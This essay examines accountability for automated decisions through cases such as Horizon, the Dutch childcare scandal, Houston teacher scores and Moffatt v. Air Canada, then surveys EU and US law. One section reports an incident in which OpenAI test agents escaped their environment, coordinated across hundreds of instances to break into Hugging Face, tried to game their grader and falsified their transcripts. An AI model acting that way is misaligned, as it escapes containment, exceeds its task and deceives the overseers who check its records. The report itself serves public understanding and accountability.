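The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of the cost of childcare, and from 2013 it used a risk score to choose which applications to check. The score came from a model trained on past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the official who reviewed a high-scoring application received no reasons for the score.

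Baum and colleagues had this kind of situation in mind. An official told only that a file was risky would naturally look for something wrong with it. An official who saw that citizenship had raised the parent's score could have objected, or at least discounted the score.

The worst harm came next, when the authority demanded repayment. If a parent received €10,000 in a year and had to contribute €1,000 of her own, but could prove that she had paid only €900, the authority would demand the whole €10,000 back. Officials believed that the law required this, and the country's highest administrative court agreed until October 2019, when it decided that the same law allowed smaller demands. Parents could appeal before then, but a judge who followed the court's reading would uphold the debt. Even a perfect explanation of the risk score would not have helped a parent who really had paid €100 too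 little.

People also came under suspicion for reasons other than the score. Investigators sometimes suspected a childcare agency of fraud and stopped the benefits of all its customers. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer at the tax authority, warned in a memo that it had wronged one agency's customers and should compensate them. Her managers did not act on the memo, and the public learned about it only in 2020. The National Ombudsman also recommended compensation in 2017, but could not order it.

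A parents' lawyer, journalists and a few members of parliament kept drawing attention to the matter. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice", and it criticised ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the following month. It had promised each victim at least €30,000, but thousands of parents were still waiting for a full assessment of their losses in 2025.

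A better explanation would probably have helped more here than in Australia, because it could have exposed the use of citizenship years earlier. But officials and parents might still have been unable to act on it, because the officials' managers ignored their own lawyer and the judges in the parents' cases were applying an all-or-nothing rule.

### Post Office Horizon

In 1999, the British Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, who run local branches as independent businesses, had to make up any shortfall it showed. If Horizon recorded that a branch should hold £14,000 and the subpostmaster could find only £9,000, she owed the Post Office £5,000 and might be prosecuted for theft or false accounting.

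Either somebody had taken the money or the software was wrong. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of the evidence about Horizon. A subpostmaster could deny taking the money, but she couldn't see the records of known faults or find out whether other branches had the same problem. The presumption made secrecy much more damaging, because the party that kept the records benefited when the court didn't see them.

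The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that about 1,000 subpostmasters were wrongfully convicted between 1999 and 2015. The public inquiry found that Post Office managers should have known the Horizon system was faulty, but they maintained that it was accurate. The inquiry also found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves as a result.

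Horizon was complicated, but the main obstacle to explaining its faults was getting access to the evidence. Fujitsu's engineers kept a log of known errors for years, but nobody with power over the Post Office made it produce this evidence until 555 subpostmasters led by Alan Bates sued and their lawyers obtained the log through the court. In December 2019, the judge found that faults in the software could have caused shortfalls.

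The sub-postmasters' lawsuit over the Post Office's software did not lead quickly to a remedy. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, but most of that went to legal costs and the firms that had financed the case. Appeal judges began to overturn convictions in larger numbers in 2021, one case or group of cases at a time. Then a television drama in January 2024 caused a public outcry, and within five months Parliament passed an act that quashed hundreds of convictions at once. Most of what ministers knew about the software in 2024 was already in the 2019 judgment, but they had more reason to act because millions of voters were angry.

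Compensation has been slow too. In *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (2026), the journalist John Hyde blames an adversarial claims process, which he attributes largely to the Post Office's own approach and not only to its lawyers. The Post Office's chair, Railton, said in *We apologise unreservedly* that 9,100 people had received over £1.2 billion, or roughly £130,000 each on average. In June 2026 a parliamentary committee was still urging ministers to clear the remaining claims in one of the schemes by the end of the year (Morning Star, *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*). The committee also wanted Fujitsu to make an interim payment immediately.

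The public inquiry has not finished assigning blame. Its chair, Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its report, on the suffering and the compensation, in July 2025. A year later, in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, Williams (2026) wrote that he was still some months from completing the other five, which will cover the whole history of the system. This is partly because the law requires him to warn everyone he intends to criticise and to consider their replies. Fairness makes this step necessary, but it prolongs the wait for subpostmasters who lost their livelihoods a quarter of a century ago.

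### Teachers in Houston

For teachers harmed by automated scoring in Houston, Texas, the best legal argument was the lack of an explanation for their scores. From 2011, the school district rated teachers partly by a score called EVAAS, which compared their pupils' progress in standardised tests with the state average. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores and kept its method secret from both the teachers and the district.

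SAS divided each teacher's raw score by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty:

index = raw score / standard error.

A teacher whose index, the raw score divided by its standard error, was below −2 received the lowest of five ratings. If the standard error is 1.5, a raw score of −2.985 gives an index of −1.99 and a raw score of −3.015 gives −2.01. An expert witness thought there was no meaningful difference between teachers with these scores, but they received different ratings. The rating mattered because the district aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it classed as ineffective. In the 2013–14 school year, 25 percent of those teachers left.

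The teachers' union sued in 2014. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas explained why the scores were impossible to check. The district did not verify them. Neither the teachers nor the union's expert could reproduce them, although the expert had seen far more of the code than any teacher would. The district admitted that mistakes could happen but would not promptly correct them, because changing one teacher's data meant paying for a new analysis that might alter everyone else's results. The judge considered this interdependence a deeper problem than the cost, because if every score depended on all the others, a teacher would need the whole district's data to show that hers was right.

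The US Constitution requires a fair procedure before the government takes away a person's property, and for many teachers that includes their job. The judge relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have their samples retested. An appeals court had ruled that a general description of the laboratory's methods was not enough. Houston's teachers had similar descriptions of EVAAS, and the judge thought these were also inadequate.

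The district objected that the teachers' claim could expose SAS's trade secrets and put the company out of business. The judge replied that SAS could keep its secrets, but the district could not then use the scores to dismiss teachers. This approach is sensible because a court can stop a public body from relying on a private company's code without having to decide how much of that code to publish.

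The teachers also argued that EVAAS was irrational because it was volatile and biased against certain kinds of classes. They lost on this point because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", so a public formula with the same weaknesses might have survived the challenge. The judge decided only that the claim about procedure was strong enough to go to trial, so the ruling was not a final judgment.

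The trial never took place. Education Week (2017) reported a settlement that October. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a statement by the AFT, the national teachers' union, the district agreed not to dismiss any teacher based on a score that the teacher could not independently test. It also paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs. The agreement did not end the use of test results. Houston Landing describes a newer evaluation system that combines lesson observations with growth in pupils' test scores. The district planned to use this system to set many employees' pay from 2026–27.

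The Houston teachers' case is the clearest counterexample to the view that explanations do little, although the teachers never received an explanation of their scores. They had a union to pay for the lawsuit, a constitutional right to a fair procedure, and a judge who could enforce it, so their employer had to choose between explaining the scores and giving them up. Rodríguez, the prisoner who could not check his COMPAS score, had the same complaint but none of these advantages.

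### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the discount up to 90 days after buying a ticket. The airline's actual policy, on another page of the website, ruled out claims after the trip. Air Canada refused to give Moffatt a refund, although one of its employees admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

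Moffatt took the dispute to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, without a lawyer. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) records that the airline gave no information about what kind of chatbot it used, but the tribunal did not need any. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customers a duty of care, that the statement was misleading, that the airline had been negligent in making it, and that relying on it had cost Moffatt money. A screenshot and the airline's own policy page were enough to prove that the statement was misleading.

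Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and answered that the airline was obviously responsible for its website, which included the chatbot. He also saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the site against another. The airline's argument resembles the computer scapegoat that Nissenbaum described in 1996, and it failed at once because the law already made the airline answerable for what it told its customers.

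Air Canada's failure to produce evidence counted against it. One of its defences failed because it relied on a contract that the company did not submit. The company also gave no evidence of the correct fare, and the tribunal accepted the figure that an employee had given Moffatt over the phone. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for two flights that should have cost C$979.48, and the tribunal awarded the difference of C$650.88 in damages. The award came about 15 months after the flights and totalled C$812.02 with interest and fees. In the Horizon prosecutions, by contrast, the organisation that held the missing evidence had benefited from its absence.

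This was a small case. Business Law Today points out that the tribunal is not a court, and the member found negligence without asking what a careful company would have done to test its chatbot. The error was also unusually easy to see because Moffatt could compare the output with a published policy, while the welfare claimant cannot look up whether she is a fraud risk. A victim can win without knowing anything about the model when the right answer is available from another source and one company is clearly accountable, but many disputed decisions meet neither condition.

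### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the most recent case, investigators could read the reasoning of the AI agents involved. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models when agents escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

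OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study how the agents behaved. They spent six days at the company and examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared on August 26, about six weeks after the attack.

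Earlier accounts of the attack on Hugging Face had suggested that one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of an error in the test, and they were looking for a way to fool the system marking their work. Hugging Face had thought the agents were after the test answers, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the marking worked. The agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks.

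An explanation based on agents' own records is less reliable when the agents may have altered those records. These agents researched ways to alter their transcripts because they expected somebody to check them. About 7 percent of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it on a small scale. The researchers also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. These problems probably do not overturn the main findings, which rest on over 70,000 messages and files as well as the transcripts, but they make it less certain why a particular agent acted as it did.

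The researchers' position also shows the difference between an investigation and a forum such as a court, which does not depend on a company's invitation. OpenAI set the dates they could cover, and its own handling of the incident was outside their remit. The company could remove any non-public information from the report except the terms of the arrangement, and it allowed them thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues say they took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They also say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. They admit they worried that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions.

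According to The Decoder, a few weeks before the report METR had called for companies to log such incidents and for independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation. That would make explanations more regular, although companies could still refuse to take part unless someone required them to.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30, and sued the company on November 16. He alleges that it misled the public about its safety practices and endangered people by testing dangerous models without proper safeguards. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reported that he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to the complaint, OpenAI told his investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed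 only 27 of these incidents.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI resisted giving details, answering subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI has replied that it published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. Its spokesperson told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has yet ruled on any of these claims.

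The lawsuit depends mostly on whether Bonta can show what OpenAI's managers and engineers knew about their models, which warnings they had in the weeks before the attack, and what they told the public. The agents' reasoning may help show that the danger was predictable, but most of the evidence will have to come from company records that Wijk and colleagues were not there to examine.

He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The civil penalties could be small by comparison. At $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants, they would total $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each. The total could be far higher if the court counted each person reached by a false statement as a separate violation.

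### Why six cases are not enough

The table compares how long people waited, counting from when the harm began.

| Case | Who could explain the system or its faults? | What produced a remedy | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Officials, and soon the public | A test case and a class action | Over 4 years until the government gave way |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Nobody explained the risk scores to caseworkers | Press, parliament and a change of mind by judges | About 7 years from the start of the risk model |
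| Horizon | Fujitsu's engineers | A group lawsuit, then a television drama and an act of Parliament | 20 years until the main judgment |
| Houston teachers | Only the vendor | A constitutional claim and a settlement | 6 years, including 3 in court |
| Moffatt | Nobody tried | A small-claims decision | 15 months |
| Hugging Face | Investigators, in part | Nothing so far | Lawsuit after 4 months |

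Moffatt got a remedy without an explanation of the chatbot, so explanation is not always necessary. It is not always sufficient either, since the Australian government kept Robodebt running for almost three years after critics had exposed its method. The Houston case shows that demanding an explanation can strengthen the rest of the chain of accountability when a court is willing to enforce the demand.

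The six cases here cannot show how often any of this happens. If 1,000 automated systems treated people wrongly and only 10 came before a court or inquiry, someone who studied those 10 would find that every victim reached a forum, and would miss the other 990. The six cases also left a long public record, mostly because a forum forced an organisation to hand over its documents. Secrecy may have been much more effective in cases that nobody has heard of, and if so, these six understate the importance of opacity.

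These cases are also a poor test of technical methods for explaining complex models. People could understand division by 26 without LIME or SHAP, and the faults in Horizon were ordinary software errors. Only the Dutch risk model and OpenAI's agents clearly involved machine learning that was hard to interpret, and neither case shows what would have happened with better explanations.

A benefits agency could produce stronger evidence fairly cheaply. It could send a specific explanation of the decision to a randomly chosen half of the people it refuses, send its usual letter to the other half, and count how many in each group appeal and how many win. A large enough trial would also show whether the explanations helped only people who also had a lawyer or an adviser.

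## What the law requires: reasons, evidence and liability

Legislators have passed laws without waiting for a trial like that. Some require an organisation to give reasons to the people its decisions affect. Others make a company pay for harm, or let an inspector examine its records, whether or not anyone can explain its system. The European Union has tried both kinds, and the welfare claimant would get different things from each.

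### A refused phone contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. Article 22 allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Article 15 lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this phrase created a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided that it did.

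An Austrian phone operator refused a customer, whom the Court calls CK, a €10-a-month contract after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. When CK asked why, the agency told her it had given certain facts about her equal weight. It also sent her a score suggesting her credit was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain how it had scored CK. The agency went to court, citing trade secrecy, and lost in October 2019. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce that final ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough, although the agency had told CK nothing more. CK sued again, and a Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what she needed. The expert said she should receive her data, the formula, the value that the formula gave to each fact about her, and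 the ranges within which people get the same value. The expert also said she should receive a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's answer.

The Court of Justice took a different approach in February 2025, holding that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and clear. The agency could not use the system's complexity as an excuse. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different, which is roughly a counterfactual explanation.

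The Court reasoned that people cannot contest a decision effectively without understanding the reasons for it. Vredenburgh makes a similar argument for a moral right to explanation. The words "actually applied" seem to require that an explanation be faithful to the procedure used. The Court did not discuss approximate methods such as LIME, but a company that used one would risk describing a procedure it had not applied. A counterfactual that the company has checked by running the model again would be safer.

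The judgment does not ban black boxes where an interpretable model does equally well, as Rudin's mandate would. But it gives organisations a reason to choose simpler models, because one that cannot explain its model will struggle to comply when somebody asks for an explanation. The Court objected to complex formulas, so a simple rule such as "3 points for each change of address" might well be acceptable.

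Austrian law had normally let companies refuse requests like CK's to protect a trade secret. The Court ruled that no country may decide such cases in advance. A company that claims secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The fraud-score vendor, for example, might have to show a judge its whole formula, and the judge might let the claimant see only the parts that affected her.

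This also partly answers the Vienna court's worry that a company could give false information. A judge who has seen the formula can compare it with the explanation, though CK cannot. Her case also shows how little a right may achieve without enforcement. More than five years after her final victory in Austria, judges were still discussing what the agency had to tell her.

### When a person makes the final decision

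Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so the agency could argue that its caseworker, not the score, stopped the claimant's benefit. The Court's 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment made this argument harder to win. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender or other third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with someone. That case was about contracts, but the same reasoning would probably apply to a caseworker who stops nearly every payment the score flags.

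If she really investigates each claimant first, the GDPR right may not apply. The EU's AI Act has a separate right for such cases. Under *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, a person can demand an explanation of a decision that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, even if an employee made the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The act's list of high-risk uses includes decisions to grant or withdraw public benefits.

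The organisation has to explain the main elements of the decision and the AI system's role in it. This could be more useful to the claimant than an explanation of the model, because the agency would have to admit that it stops payments based on a score meant for selecting files.

AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 of the AI Act only fills gaps, because it applies only where no other EU law gives the same right. Article 86 also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, since the act does not count this as AI. A scheme like Robodebt, which divided annual incomes by 26, would probably fall outside it. The GDPR does not exclude such software.

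The European consumer organisation BEUC wants the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 86. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), it proposes that organisations explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and justify any refusal. People could then take what they learn to the authority that enforces the act. BEUC fears that the right to explanation will otherwise become "a purely formal obligation".

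### Has the EU postponed the right to an explanation?

In July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act, moving the main duties for systems like the fraud score from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed three sections of the act, which cover which systems count as high-risk, what requirements they must meet, and what their makers and users must do. Article 86 is in a later chapter, on enforcement and remedies, so it still applies from the act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows this by setting out the old and new wording together.

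Formally, then, the right already exists, but the agency could argue that no system is legally high-risk until the postponed rules on classification begin. The claimant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the act's list of uses, and that the reasons given in the amendment for the delay, missing technical standards and unprepared authorities, don't prevent an agency from telling someone why it stopped her benefit.

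The agency has a stronger argument if it was already using the score. The amended act applies to high-risk systems introduced before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, which also appears in FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). If this exemption covers Article 86, the claimant may have no right under that article for nearly four more years. The vendor's yearly retraining might end the exemption sooner, but only if a court considered it a significant design change.

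### American credit notices

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give refused applicants reasons since the 1970s. A lender normally has 30 days to send the main reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific, so "you did not reach the required score" is not enough. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, stated that lenders could not avoid this duty by using an algorithm too complex to understand. The duty would remain even if the bureau withdrew that guidance, because it comes from an act of Congress.

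The notices can still be very brief. The official commentary on the rules suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and it does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. A lender can list "length of residence" without adding that it was too short.

Lenders also have some choice about which reasons to give. The commentary accepts a comparison with all applicants or with those who only just passed. Recall the borrower with an income of 50,000 and debts of 30,000, whose lender calculates 2 × income − 3 × debt in units of 10,000. Suppose the two comparison groups have these averages:

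| Compared with | Average income | Average debt | Points she lost on income | Points she lost on debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 50,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 3 |
| Applicants who just passed | 65,000 | 30,000 | 3 | 0 |

A lender using the first comparison would cite her debt as the reason, and a lender using the second would cite her income. Both notices would be accurate, because the reason depends on the comparison, just as SHAP's figures depend on the reference applicant.

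The notices at least give people something to check. If a lender relied on a credit report, the applicant can get a free copy and dispute any errors in it. But researchers cannot easily measure how much the notices help. The duty covers lenders throughout the country, so there is no similar group of refused applicants without a right to reasons to use as a comparison.

### Winning a case without an explanation

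The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), helps people who cannot explain what went wrong. It counts software as a product and covers products first sold or used from 9 December 2026. According to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, legislators revised the directive partly because injured people had difficulty gathering evidence as products became more complex.

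Suppose a patient's insulin pump usually gives her about 4 units with lunch, and one day its software gives her 12. Her blood sugar collapses and she spends a week in hospital. Nobody treating her can tell why the software chose that dose. Her claim against the manufacturer would go like this:

1. She normally has to prove that the pump was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. She does not have to prove that anyone was careless.
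2. She gives the court the pump's dose history and her hospital records. If these make her claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and complaints from other patients. The court limits the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also make the manufacturer present the evidence in a form that she can easily understand.
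3. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the pump was defective. It presumes the same if she shows that the pump obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury.
4. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if defects of that kind typically cause such injuries.
5. Suppose the manufacturer discloses everything and her expert still cannot work out what the software did. If the technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she needs to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The court must then presume it.
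6. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance by proving that she told the pump she was eating three times her usual lunch.

The directive does not set a probability threshold for "likely", so countries could interpret the fifth step differently. But a manufacturer that keeps its evidence secret now weakens its own case. In the Horizon prosecutions, the presumption that computers worked properly meant that secrecy helped the Post Office instead.

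The directive also reduces the barriers that Nissenbaum described. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide the cost. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can sue the importer. Companies cannot disclaim this liability in their terms of service.

The law also closes part of Matthias's responsibility gap. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after sale. Manufacturers can usually escape liability for a defect that arose after sale, but not if it came from software under their control. However, a manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries can exclude this defence for some products. The maker of a neural network that no expert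 understands has a reason to use this defence, so opacity may still protect some companies.

### Losses that the directive leaves out

The directive provides compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not for financial loss or discrimination alone. The welfare claimant could use it only if losing her benefit had caused a harm it covers, such as illness, and she would still have to persuade a court that a fraud score can be unsafe in the directive's sense.

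In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some circumstances, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. Victims could have claimed for any loss that their national law compensates, including purely financial losses in many countries. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect the EU's legislators to agree.

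Without that law, someone who loses money because of a faulty score has to rely on national rules about fault and evidence, which vary between countries. The GDPR also gives a right to compensation, but only if somebody has broken it. An agency might process the claimant's data lawfully, explain its score honestly and still be wrong about her. Her best hope would then be the tribunal, which could restore her benefit without finding anyone at fault, but might never find out what was wrong with the vendor's model.

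### Inspectors and auditors

A regulator can investigate a system before anyone sues. The amendment that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties also strengthened the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the largest AI developers. For the systems it oversees, such as chatbots whose makers also built the underlying model, the Office can order a company to provide access and explanations, keep its records and admit inspectors to its premises.

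If the company refuses, the office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5 percent of the company's average daily worldwide turnover. A company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion averages €100 million a day, so its penalty could reach €5 million for each day it refuses. A court can review the penalties. These explanations go to officials with the expertise to question them and the power to act on them.

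National authorities, not the AI Office, would normally supervise a benefits agency. The amended act lets equality bodies and similar organisations obtain documents about a system through those authorities. An equality body could therefore investigate whether the score disadvantages migrants, even if no migrant had appealed. But the duty to write many of these documents has been postponed until December 2027, so there may be few to obtain before then.

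The United States has chosen a voluntary approach for its leading AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord at the White House in September 2026 and agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January, shortly after the deadline for hiring the auditors who might be expected to apply them.

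In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An auditor can report a dangerous fault to the company's board, and the board can order changes. If the board does nothing, it breaks a promise, but its inaction alone does not break the law.

That could change, because President Trump plans to create a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the accord binding. A public promise can also have legal consequences. California's suit against OpenAI rests partly on the claim that the company misled people about its safety practices, and an auditor's unpublished warning would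 be valuable evidence in a case like that.

### What the claimant could use

The four links below come from the earlier argument about remedies: an explanation, a responsible party, access to a forum, and a forum that acts.

| Rule | Could the claimant use it? | Link it strengthens |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes, if the caseworker relies heavily on the score | Explanation, and access if the reasons give her grounds to appeal |
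| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, but perhaps not until 2030 | Explanation, and tracing, because the agency must describe the score's role |
| American credit notices | No, they cover only credit | Explanation |
| Product Liability Directive | Only if she suffered a kind of damage it covers | Tracing, and the forum's ability to act without a full explanation |
| AI Act inspections | Indirectly, through a public body | Access, because the body can investigate without an appeal |
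| White House accord | No | None for her, though auditors may help a company's board to act |

People who value reasons object that liability can compensate victims without telling them why they were harmed. The new directive could encourage this. Suppose the pump manufacturer expects to pay the patient €30,000 if it loses, and its records show that the same fault injured 500 other people. If each of them also won €30,000, it would owe another €15 million. The manufacturer might prefer to withhold the records, let the court presume a defect and pay her, while other patients kept using the pump.

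Supporters of liability can reply that the manufacturer would face the same presumption in the next case, and repeated payments would give it a reason to repair the software. Those payments would follow only if the other patients suspected the pump. The directive requires countries to publish final judgments from their appeal courts and highest courts, but a company can avoid such a judgment by settling.

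Compensation may still be enough for someone who can buy a different pump, but the claimant has to deal with the same agency next month. If it pays her the arrears without an explanation, she will not know whether to file her reports sooner or correct a mistake in her file, and the score may flag her again.

Legislators can combine the strategies by making organisations pay for failing to explain. An American applicant can sue a lender that does not give the required reasons, and can recover her losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. European data protection authorities can fine organisations that ignore requests like CK's, but the GDPR lets each country decide whether public bodies can be fined. In a country that exempts them, a private credit agency could be fined for refusing to explain its score, while the welfare agency could not.
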